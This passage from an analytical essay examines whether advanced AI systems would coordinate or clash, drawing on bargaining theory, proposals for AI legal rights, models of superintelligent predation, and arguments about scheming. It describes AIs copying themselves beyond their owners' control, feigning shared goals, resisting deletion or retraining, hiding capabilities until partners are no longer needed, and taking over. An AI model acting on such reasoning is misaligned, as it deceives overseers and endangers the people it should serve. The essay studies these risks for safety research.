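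Clifton first suggests that each AI could add a fallback to its commitment, so that if their demands clash, they try a second bargaining procedure, and perhaps a third, before fighting. This could prevent a war, but it also makes being firm more attractive. If the fallback gave each AI 45 units, being firm would be better than being flexible whatever the other did. Both would then be firm and get 45 each, whereas two flexible AIs would have got 50 each.

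### Making a clash less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement designed to avoid that side effect. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld develop it in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). They start from the problem that two players of Chicken may not see even a fair coin toss as an improvement. If each expects the other to swerve, each thinks a coin toss would leave it worse off. Each also has a reason to claim that it expects this, even if it doesn't.

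The solution is to replace the game with a better one that the players should play exactly as they would the original. In the paper's example, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more. But 8 is the largest total in the game, and the players can share it if they can pay each other. They agree in advance that each will write down "dare" or "swerve", and that the two notes will determine what they actually do and who pays whom.

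| What the players choose | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", for instance, the second concedes and the first pays it 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they really collide or both swerve. Every payoff in the new game is half the old payoff plus 2.5, so a player who had reason to dare before has the same reason now. Neither player can do worse than it would have done in the original game, and they don't have to agree on how that game would have ended.

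The players clash just as often as before, but each clash does them much less harm. The method also assumes that they will treat the two games alike because the payoffs have the same structure, which is plausible but not logically guaranteed. In some games, the method can't work at all. In the contest over 100 units, every peaceful outcome already uses all the units, so A and B can't improve any of those outcomes for both of them. Because the payoffs for those outcomes can't change, the scale of the payoffs is fixed too, and the outcome of a clash has to stay at 40 each.

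Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outsider. In the contest, A and B would agree that if both choose to be firm, they will take 40 units each instead of fighting and give the remaining 20 to the outsider, who pays them in advance for the chance of receiving it. A and B face the same choice as before, but they also have a payment that they keep whatever happens. Such improvements exist in nearly every game in which the total payoff can vary. However, the scheme needs an outsider that can pay and doesn't suspect that A and B know more than it does about how likely they are to clash. If the contest is over control of the world, there may be no such outsider.

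All these agreements have to bind the players. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, such as a promise never to use a particular weapon. An AI could make such a promise without showing anyone its code. But catching a broken promise later deters an AI only if somebody can still punish it.

Clifton also mentions surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less harmful. Developers would design an AI to respond to threats of a harmless act, such as simulating clouds, the same way it responds to threats against what its overseer values. A blackmailer could then threaten to simulate clouds, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

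### Different ideas of a fair deal

Agents can fail to agree even if none of them is trying to get more than its fair share. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use the example of two people choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Going to Bach together gives them 4 and 1, going to Stravinsky together gives them 2 each, and going separately gives them nothing. Bach has the larger total, while Stravinsky is better for whoever does worse. Tossing a coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Each choice follows a respectable principle, but two people who follow different principles may go to separate concerts and get nothing.

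Stastny and colleagues tested this with simple learning agents. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, agents usually cooperated even with partners they had never met in training. In two games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, agents trained separately did slightly worse together if they followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. In one of those games, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

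The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of a single one. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again from its own set, and it punished only real cheating. Coordination now failed only between agents whose sets had nothing in common. But a flexible agent follows the standard of any partner that refuses to change, so a developer who expects to meet flexible agents has a reason to build a stubborn one. A developer who fears meeting another stubborn agent has a reason to build a flexible one, so it isn't obvious which kind developers would choose.

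In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a University College London thesis, Baumann (2022) argues that intelligent agents don't automatically bargain well, because bargaining is a distinct skill. This seems fairly hopeful, since developers can train a skill. Among other things, Baumann wants agents to settle for partial cooperation when full cooperation fails, and to punish in proportion to the offence.

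The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* is more pessimistic. It argues that two highly skilled negotiators could still fail to agree, because skill does not determine which standard of fairness or which starting beliefs are right. Two AIs might start from different assumptions about how often threats are bluffs, perhaps because of random differences in their training, and each could be reasonable by its own standards. As a human parallel, the article cites the ultimatum game, in which one person offers a share of some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Average offers were usually between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

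The article argues that the AIs can't be guaranteed to agree on a rule for choosing between standards, because any such rule would favour one of them. They would have to bargain over the rule, then over how to choose it, and in principle this never ends. In practice people often stop at the first rule both sides can accept, and the article acknowledges that advanced AIs might reason their way to one too, so the regress doesn't make failure the normal result. According to the article, it would be better for developers to deal with the problem in advance, while they still can't tell which arrangement would favour whom. They could make their separate systems compatible or build a single joint system, and the article tentatively favours the joint system on altruistic grounds.

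### Why AGIs might lack the remedies

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might be unable to use the remedies for hidden information and broken promises. The first is early competition. To win trust, an AGI might have to design a more transparent successor, which takes time and effort, and a rival that skipped this work could get dangerously far ahead. Neither AGI could then risk building the transparent design first, even though it would be the safest for both.

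An early AGI might also be able to start a destructive war before it gained the abilities that would help it avoid one, such as inspecting a rival, designing a successor or foreseeing where its own commitments would lead. It would then be little better than people at making peace, though perhaps much better at fighting. This scenario assumes that several AGIs develop side by side and fairly slowly. It could happen even if optimists are right about mature systems.

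The remaining reason could apply even to mature systems. How willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight may depend on so many details that nobody can summarise them. To find out, another civilisation might have to run simulations that need a lot of computing power, and it might still be unable to check that it had received the real information. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that every agent has to rely on a simplified model of the others, and that the model will sometimes be wrong. Several agents might each push a shared system by a small, safe amount and together push it past the point where it starts to harm them all. This could happen without any agent rejecting a deal, because none of them would know that they needed one.

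Partial progress on these problems could make things worse. Clifton notes that an agent may make more threats once they become more credible, and that the losses from carrying them out could exceed the losses that the extra credibility prevents.

### How training could produce spite

An agent with conflict-seeking preferences loses less from conflict, so it will accept a narrower range of deals. In the contest between equals, any split that gives each AI more than 40 units is better for both than war. Suppose both AIs are spiteful, and each subtracts half of the other's units from its own score. War is now worth 20 points to each, and an AI needs at least 46.7 units from a split to do as well. The range of acceptable splits shrinks from 20 units to less than 7.

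An AI that is unsure of its rival's strength can easily miss a range that narrow. Clifton also includes a taste for risk among these preferences. But binding promises would still help two AIs that liked gambling, because they could gamble for all 100 units instead of fighting, and the loser would have to accept the result.

Clifton suggests that developers might create a spiteful AI by accident, by scoring systems against their rivals. For example, one of two systems in training might be able to give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. Rewarding each system for its own points would discourage this move, but keeping whichever system scores higher would encourage it, because the system gains 2 points on its rival. Evolutionary theorists have described similar pressures towards spite and towards aggression against outsiders in animals and people.

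Spite works best in small contests. With nine rivals instead of one, the same move loses the system 1 point and lowers the rivals' average by only a third of a point, so the system falls behind. Developers could discourage spite by rewarding absolute scores. It is uncertain whether a system that learned to harm opponents in training would still be disposed to harm others elsewhere. Clifton offers the evolutionary work as an analogy, which is much weaker evidence than an experiment on AI systems would be.

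AIs could also learn such preferences from people. A system that infers its users' preferences from their behaviour might copy a grudge or bias that they would reject on reflection.

### How often agreement would fail

It is much harder to estimate how often capable agents would fail to agree than to show that they can, because the answer depends on figures that nobody has for future AI systems. In the example of hidden strength, A risks a war only because of the particular probability and war losses assumed. If A thought the probability that B was weak was one third instead of one half, the low offer would be worth about 41 units to A, and A would make the safe offer, which leaves it 44. A would also make the safe offer if war destroyed 30 units instead of 20, because that offer would then leave it 51 units, while the low offer would still be worth 50. A more destructive war can therefore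 be less likely, though it is worse if it happens.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides whether a particular war breaks out. In the example, A makes the same low offer every time, and peace or war depends on which B it happens to meet. Even a researcher who knew that two AIs were hiding their strength from each other couldn't conclude that they would fight.

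The risk could also be higher than the theory suggests. Fearon set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm, although he thought such cases were very important in practice. A company might likewise profit from its AI's aggression while everyone else bears most of the damage.

Most of these failures concern a particular deal and don't make an AI uncooperative in general. The A that makes a low offer gets peace half the time, and an AI that commits itself to 58 units hopes its rival will agree. Only extreme spite or unforgivingness would produce an AI that refuses every settlement short of total victory, and Clifton considers those extremes unlikely. The theory therefore gives much more support to scenarios in which generally cooperative AIs have a disastrous breakdown than to scenarios with an AI that never cooperates with anyone.

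## The case that uncooperative AI would be deterred or weeded out

An AI system that doesn't care about agreements may still keep them if breaking them would leave it worse off, just as a thief may pay for his shopping when there is a guard at the door. Some writers think this would protect people from most AI systems with alien goals, because such systems would gain more from trading with people than from robbing them. Others expect customers, partners and rivals to get rid of uncooperative systems before those systems can do much damage.

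### Trade under the law

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear well before any AI could take over the world. People could modify or delete these agents at any time, which would leave the agents little chance of achieving their goals. An agent might therefore try to copy itself to computers its owner doesn't control, or pretend to share its owner's goals. Barnett suggests giving AI agents the legal right to own property, make contracts and bring claims in court. An agent with these rights could pursue its goals openly and would have more to lose by breaking the rules.

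Barnett's example is an AI that wants only paperclips. If its abilities are roughly human, stealing them is a bad plan, because it risks being shut down and getting none. If it can earn money, it can buy them instead, without having to like people or respect the law. Barnett admits that the argument fails for an AI that wants to steal for its own sake, though he thinks few possible goals are like that. He also wants people to keep some controls on AI alongside the new rights.

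A critic commenting on the post replied that an AI would look for profitable ways around any law. Owning property would get the AI more paperclips, but owning property and secretly starting a pandemic might get it even more, since AIs don't get sick. Suppose an AI has 100 units of wealth and would have 200 after a pandemic, but has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. It can expect 120 units from the crime, so it goes ahead. In this example, punishment deters the AI only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. Fearon's theory of war suggests that the two sides should look for a deal instead, but here people would be paying the AI not to release the disease, which is extortion, and another AI could make the same demand soon afterward.

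Starting a pandemic may be against an AI's interests while people still do most of the work, because the resulting recession would hurt many AIs too. But the same calculation applies to any crime that is profitable and hard to trace, so Barnett's proposal depends on detection at least as much as on trade. Human law also works partly because most people, including most judges and police officers, obey most laws without working out whether they could get away with breaking them. AIs might not do the same, and if every agent made that calculation, someone would also have to monitor the enforcers.

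### Changing the game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a similar proposal as a game. They start from current law, under which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. The company will want to do so even if the AI's goals differ only partly from its own, because a replacement that fits better is worth more. The AI therefore has a reason to resist. Since the police and other authorities would side with the company, the AI also has a reason to disarm everybody else. The company gains from shutting the AI down, but the whole population shares the danger that it will fight back.

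In the game, each side can either attack, trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and carry on with its own activities. The table lists the payoff to people first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is the cap exchange again with far more at stake, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

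A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court to enforce it and nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. People couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI became more capable, and it would make the AI better off only by making people worse off. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts, so Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could sell a vaccine for computing time, and later sell another. In their example, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. The gains from trade can still add up to more, because the two sides can trade any number of times but attack only once.

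With these numbers, trade becomes worth more than a surprise attack after 1,667 exchanges if both sides value later exchanges as highly as the present one. If they value each exchange even 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade is worth about 3,000, less than a surprise attack. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the proposal works only if the players are very patient or the gains from trade are large.

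Even when trade is valuable enough to make peace possible, attacking can still make sense. Suppose that peaceful trade would be worth 10,000 to each side in the long run. Trading is then the best reply to a partner that trades, but if the other side is about to attack, attacking brings 1,000 and trading brings nothing. The new rights have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side should trade if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will trade. If trade were worth only 6,000, that chance would have to be above one half. So rights for AI could make peace an equilibrium, and more valuable trade would reduce the trust it requires, but two players that fear being attacked could still go to war.

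Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, describes a situation in which an AGI and humanity could each destroy the other. They might fight even if both were well disposed, and trying to control the AGI could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, report that Totschnig models the situation as a stag hunt. He concludes that humanity should surrender first, as long as the chance that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

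A simple calculation shows where such a threshold might come from. Suppose that peace is worth 100 to people, victory in a war 60 and elimination nothing, and that people would win a war half the time. War is then worth 30 on average, and surrender is better if the probability that the AGI means well is above 0.3. But most people would rate elimination far further below victory than this. The lower they rate it, the closer the threshold gets to 0.5, their chance of winning the war. People who thought they would probably win would therefore need to be fairly sure that the AGI meant well before surrendering.

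Mossakowski and Grass find Totschnig much too pessimistic. They object that his model gives each player a single choice between attack and surrender, although people could show in smaller steps that they were willing to cooperate. For example, developers could negotiate an AI's goals with it and give it more autonomy as it proved cooperative. This seems better than surrender because people could stop if it went badly. But it wouldn't expose an AI that meant to attack later, since such an AI would also cooperate until it was strong enough.

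Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power, meaning roughly human ability with wide margins on either side. People can switch off a weaker system, while a much stronger one might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would help keep AI systems within the range where trade could deter them from attacking.

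### A superintelligence that collects taxes

An AI far more capable than any human, usually called a superintelligence, might still have reasons to limit what it takes from people. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models one that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson removes people's defences one at a time to see when the AI would steal everything.

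At first, people can punish the superintelligence for theft, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. It then buys zinc instead of stealing it, provided that people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Otherwise, it knows they won't punish it.

Thompson next considers a superintelligence that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it steals everything, it loses much of its future income, because people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. It may therefore prefer to take only as much as people will tolerate. Even if people have no rival to turn to, they have little reason to mine more zinc after losing everything, so the superintelligence may still do better by taxing them.

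Whether a superintelligence would tax people rather than steal everything they have depends on its patience. Suppose that stealing everything brings it 10 units this year and 2 in every later year, while taxing brings it 6 every year. Compared with taxing, stealing gains it 4 units this year but loses it 4 in every later year, so it prefers to tax if it values a unit next year at more than half a unit today. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because digital systems can be backed up and have no natural lifespan. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted the limit would produce more.

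In the worst case, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take anything and has no stake in later years. Thompson borrows an answer from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can produce barely enough to live on, so that they are hardly worth robbing, and offer to produce more for a buyer that pays in advance. The superintelligence will pay if it values zinc delivered later more than ignoring people and doing something else.

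Thompson concludes that complete predation occurs only if the superintelligence is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. The milder outcomes can still be dreadful. He accepts that the model allows for slavery, in which the owner feeds and educates its slaves to make them more productive.

He also notes that people would have nowhere to go if the superintelligences colluded. This is a problem for anyone who expects advanced AIs to cooperate very well, because the better they are at making deals, the more easily they can agree not to compete for people, or to divide up what people own. Competition between AIs protects people in this model only if the AIs fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all.

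A more basic assumption is that human output is worth having. Suppose that after seizing the mines, the superintelligence could run them with machines and get 8 units a year instead of 2. Stealing would then bring it 10 units this year and 8 in every later year, while taxing would still bring only 6. Since stealing brings more every year, no amount of patience would make it hold back. If the machines took years to build, a patient superintelligence would be more dangerous, because it would be more willing to invest in them.

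### What a weak partner is worth

Thompson answers that people could have a comparative advantage in producing zinc even if the superintelligence were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein make the same argument about human labour in general. Suppose that in a day an AI can design 1,000 chips or refine 100 units of zinc, while a man can design one chip or refine 2 units of zinc. For each unit of zinc it refines, the AI gives up 10 chips, while the man gives up only half a chip. If the AI buys zinc from him at one chip per unit, both gain, even though the AI can refine zinc fifty times faster.

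But the man needs land, food and energy. Suppose the AI could use the same resources to produce 50 units of zinc a day. Employing him brings it at most 2 units a day, even if it pays him nothing. It would therefore gain at least 48 more units a day by taking the resources and letting him starve. If it lost 1,000 units in taking them, it would make up the loss within 21 days.

The theory of comparative advantage is sound, but it compares trade with no trade and assumes that both parties keep what they own. If the man owns his land and somebody can enforce his ownership, he is safe even if his labour is worthless. If he rents the land, an AI that never breaks the law can still ruin him by outbidding him, because the land is worth 50 units a day to the AI and he earns 2. Giving AIs property rights would therefore do little for people who had no property.

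Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman made the general objection in *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010) that an AI which cooperates for gain will do so only while it needs its partners. Salib and Goldstein expect people to be useful for longer than many others expect, partly because people may remain better at some valuable tasks after AIs have overtaken them at most others. Mossakowski and Grass hope that human creativity, emotion and unpredictability will keep AGIs interested, but nobody knows whether an AGI would value these things, or whether it would need billions of people to supply them.

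Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) rejects as misleading the common pessimistic argument that AI won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Ants could do many jobs that people would gladly pay for, such as working in spaces too small for us or carrying out surveillance unnoticed. We don't hire them because we can't explain the job to them or agree on a price. People can talk to AI systems, so our failure to trade with ants is little reason to expect AI systems to have no use for us.

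Grace's point shows that even a very weak partner can be worth hiring, but not that the stronger partner will keep the weaker one alive. If people could talk to ants, a homeowner might hire some to clean the pipes, but only until a cheaper machine was available. A builder who needed the ground under a nest might pay the ants to leave, or might find it cheaper to dig. An AI that can design its own machines could replace human workers in much the same way.

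### Being left alone

An AI with no use for people might also leave them alone. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to find rodents. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimmers usually go somewhere else. People mostly ignore plankton. Cooperation, avoidance and indifference are much more common in nature than extermination. Some optimists expect the same between people and AGI. They argue that greater ability would make it easier for an AGI to wipe people out, but also easier to work with them or find resources elsewhere.

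The average over all species is probably too reassuring. People and plankton coexist partly because people rarely want what plankton have. The fairer comparison is with animals whose habitat people want. Farmers who clear a rainforest kill many animals without bearing them any ill will. An expanding AGI would need land, energy and materials that people use. Still, the examples show that greater ability alone doesn't determine whether a stronger party attacks. Much depends on whether the weaker party is in the way and how hard it is to avoid.

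Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent superintelligence to do less damage. The payment would have to leave the AI better off than doing the damage would, and a weak side has little to offer. In the contest over 100 units, if an AI would win a war against people 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only one unit, the AI can expect about 98 units from fighting and people about 1. Both sides would prefer a deal that gives people between 1 and 2 units. Such a deal would avoid war and count as cooperation in the technical sense, but people now control nearly all the resources and would lose almost all of them.

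The argument from trade therefore holds for AIs of roughly human power that still need human work and are subject to enforceable laws. It weakens as AIs come to need people less, and an AI that can replace human workers and win a war with few losses has little reason to trade. Such an AI could still be harmless for another reason, such as caring about people.

### Losing customers and partners

Selection might remove uncooperative AIs even if their incentives never changed. Companies withdraw models that customers dislike, and AI agents may stop dealing with partners that cheat them. An uncooperative system would end up with fewer running copies, less money and fewer allies. If this continued long enough, most of the surviving systems would be cooperative, even if none of them understood why cooperation benefited them.

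Mark Waser, who has written on machine ethics, makes the much stronger claim that intelligence beyond some point requires cooperation. No single person could design and build a modern computer, and an AI cut off from everyone else's knowledge might soon stop improving. But an AI could get much of that knowledge by reading what people publish, or by stealing it. It could also cooperate with copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein observe that millions of copies of an AI are best described as a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. Such an AI could meet a need for cooperation by dividing work among its copies, as a large company does among its employees, and still refuse to deal with people.

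Markets also select for behaviour that customers can see. A company that replaces every AI whose goals differ from its own gives each remaining AI a reason to hide any difference. The company may end up with AIs that share its goals or AIs that are good at appearing to, and it can't tell which from its sales figures. Customers care most about how a system treats them, so a firm may be pleased when its AI negotiator cheats a competitor. As Clifton warned, competition can even favour spite.

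### When refusing stops being expensive

The theory of repeated games describes more exactly when cheats lose. Suppose two AIs can help each other every time they meet. An AI loses 1 unit by helping and its partner gains 3, so if both help, each gains 2 units per meeting. If either refuses, the other never helps it again.

An AI that refuses to help today saves 1 unit but gives up 2 at every later meeting. If the chance of meeting again is always *w*, the AI can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) later meetings. Helping is better when 2*w*/(1 − *w*) is more than 1, or when *w* is above one third. More generally, helping is better when the chance of another meeting is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

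Suppose the AI is 90% likely to meet its partner again, which is far above the threshold, but it is building machines to do the partner's work. It thinks there is only a 30% chance that it will still need the partner next time. The chance that it will both meet the partner and need its help is then 27%, which is below the threshold, so it refuses to cooperate today. It does this even though its character hasn't changed and the partner is still as useful as before.

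If both sides know exactly when the AI will have machines that can replace its partner, cooperation can collapse much earlier. At the last meeting before that date, the AI has no future help to lose, so it will refuse to help. The partner foresees this and won't help at that meeting either. Neither side then has future help to lose at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The AI can avoid this collapse by keeping the machines secret. It would then go on helping until shortly before it could do without the partner, and its record up to that point would look the same as a reliable partner's. Years of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that an AI close to needing nobody would keep cooperating.

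Trivedi and colleagues reply to the argument from selection in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that selection favours cooperation only when agents meet the same partners repeatedly, can identify them, and have time to punish cheating. They add that people often deploy AI in ways that break these conditions.

With the same numbers, deterrence depends heavily on whether partners can recognise a cheat and how quickly they detect the cheating. An AI that has cheated may come back as a fresh copy under another name. If its partners recognise it only 30% of the time, the chance that they will meet it again and know what it did falls from 90% to 27%, which is too low to deter it. If a partner goes on helping for ten meetings before it notices that it is getting nothing back, the cheat gains 3 units at each of those meetings instead of 2, and cooperation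 pays only if the chance of each further meeting is above about 90%. If detection takes twenty meetings, which two programs could get through in less than a second, that chance has to be above about 95%.

Developers could restore some of these conditions by giving AI agents lasting identities, keeping shared records of who had cheated, or delaying payment until the buyer had checked the goods. The people who build and deploy the systems therefore partly determine how strongly selection favours cooperation. The argument doesn't justify assuming that a market will produce cooperative AI whatever its rules.

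Selection also works only on systems that don't destroy everyone else when they fail. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 AI systems are uncooperative, and that customers and partners drive out 90% of those each year. Only five would be left after a year. If the worst any of them can do is defraud its customers, selection has worked well. But if one could cause a catastrophe within a week, it would do so long before it was driven out. Selection is therefore a fair reason to expect everyday commercial AI to cooperate with anyone who can recognise it and take their business elsewhere. It gives little reason to ignore an AI that could win outright the first time it refused to cooperate, because nobody would then be able to punish it.

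## The argument from the breadth of possible AI designs

Even if incentives and competition discouraged nearly every AI system from refusing to coordinate, there could still be exceptions. Some people think exceptions must at least be possible, because AI designs can differ so much. Their argument is short:

1. The space of possible AI designs is vast.
2. Nothing in general intelligence as such requires a disposition to coordinate.
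3. So some possible AGI does not coordinate.

The claim about the space of designs owes most to Yudkowsky, and the claim about intelligence to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured all human minds as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. He suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, so it makes little sense to ask what "AIs" in general will do. There could be 2 to the power of a trillion minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. He argued that each of them is another chance for a claim about all these minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one has some property to be true. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Yampolskiy treats minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

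However, a large number of possible designs doesn't guarantee that some of them would refuse to coordinate. There are infinitely many even numbers, and none of them is odd. Similarly, every mind that fits into a trillion bits needs energy to run. The size of the space supports the argument only if nothing about intelligence rules out refusal, so the argument depends mostly on that claim.

Bostrom (2012) supports that claim in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and final goals can vary more or less independently. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. He notes that an alien from a social species might resent free riders or care about its reputation, because evolution could have given it such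 feelings. An AI need not care about either, and could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

His account suggests a simple way to design an AGI that refuses to coordinate. A designer could take an AGI that searches for plans to achieve its goal and add a rule that discards every plan involving an agreement. The AGI could still prove theorems, design chips and predict what others would do. The rule would often make it less likely to achieve its goal, but it would still perform as well as people on most intellectual tasks. This design is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a non-coordinating AGI is impossible.

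Someone could object that such a system isn't really intelligent. Bostrom answers that a system may fail a demanding test of rationality and still be very powerful. Its danger doesn't depend on whether we call it intelligent. Müller and Cannon make a related objection, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini discuss in *Artificial Intelligence*. Müller and Cannon accept that orthogonality might hold for skill at planning, but they argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals, and that an AI able to do so would seek rational and ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that people capable of reflection have still threatened large parts of humanity.

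### Whether goals give an AI reason to coordinate

A better reply is that an AI's reason to coordinate comes from its goals and the presence of other agents, whether or not intelligence itself requires coordination. This resembles Bostrom's other main idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Coordination isn't one of Bostrom's main examples, but an AI that wants digits of pi can use computers it gets through a deal just as well as computers it builds. If deals were useful for almost every goal, it would be odd for an AGI to refuse them.

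But the usefulness of deals depends much more on circumstances. Having a goal gives an AI reason to choose whatever serves that goal best, even if it is the only agent in the world. Whether a deal serves the goal best depends on what others can offer and whether they can punish a refusal. Suppose the AI that wants digits of pi can get 150 computers by trading. It could also try to seize everyone's computers, which would bring it 1,000 if it succeeded and leave it with none if it failed. It trades if its chance of success is below 15% and attacks if the chance is higher. A new weapon could move that chance across the threshold without changing the AI's goal or intelligence. Bostrom warns, as Fox and Shulman did, that such cooperation lasts only as long as it serves the AI's goal.

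Circumstances might also lead an AI to change its goals. Bostrom, and later Miller and colleagues, suggested that an AI might make keeping its promises a final goal, but only an AI that needed partners would have this reason to do so.

So the reply doesn't refute the claim about intelligence, but it does narrow down which AIs would refuse. Most goals give an AI no reason to reject a deal that serves them best, so an AI that rejects one must have something unusual about it, such as spite, a rule against agreements or a flaw in its reasoning. But an AI that refuses because it can do better alone could have almost any goal. The design-space argument is strongest for the unusual AIs, though those that would do better alone are probably the greater danger.

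### Possible and likely

An AGI can be possible even if there is no real chance that anyone will build it. Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. A commenter on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012) distinguished the practically boundless number of possible AIs from those that people could invent in the near future. Bales and colleagues apply the same distinction to goals. Human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain the goals of real systems. Those are the goals that matter, and they may be quite unlike the goals of most possible systems.

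An uncooperative design could also be extremely rare among possible designs and still be likely to be built, because somebody wants it. For example, a developer worried about AIs colluding might deliberately train one to reject every offer from another AI. Even if uncooperative designs were very common among possible designs, they could be unlikely to be built because nobody had any reason or means to do so.

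The breadth of possible designs also counts against other confident predictions about AI. Bostrom points out that designers could build an AI that places no intrinsic value on its own survival. So the premise used to show that an AGI might refuse to coordinate also shows that an AGI need not care about staying alive, and that it might accept every deal it is offered. Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could do without goals, in the sense relevant here, and such an AI would have no aims of its own to fight for.

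Bostrom still expects AIs to usually have a reason to survive, because even an AI that places no final value on survival will usually need to exist to achieve whatever else it wants. Similarly, the possibility of AIs that don't value cooperation for its own sake doesn't show that AIs will usually lack reasons to cooperate. Anyone who thinks self-preservation is a strong tendency despite the breadth of possible minds can't use that breadth alone to dismiss a tendency to coordinate.

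Clifton and colleagues made a related point in 2022. They thought disagreements about the value of technical work to reduce AI conflict were probably about how likely and how large the conflicts would be, rather than whether the work could logically make a difference. They compared this with the debate over AI goals, in which early writers such as Bostrom emphasised orthogonality to answer people who thought dangerous goals were impossible or incoherent. Most of that debate has since moved to technical reasons for expecting such goals.

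Public arguments about AI and human extinction seem to follow a similar pattern. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about matters such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

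### Counting the designs

One could argue that if far more possible AI designs refuse to coordinate than cooperate, a trained AI is likely to refuse too. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument of this form about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. By this reasoning, there are "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

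Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. In their example, researchers trained a network on only 992 of the 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, which have 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all the functions that give the right sums for those 992 pairs give wrong sums for most of the others, so the counting argument implies that the network will fail on new pairs. But networks trained this way do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

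Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these bad networks were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training found, one of which got 98.5% of new examples right. Uncooperative AIs could likewise exist in enormous numbers, close to cooperative ones, and ordinary training might still never produce them.

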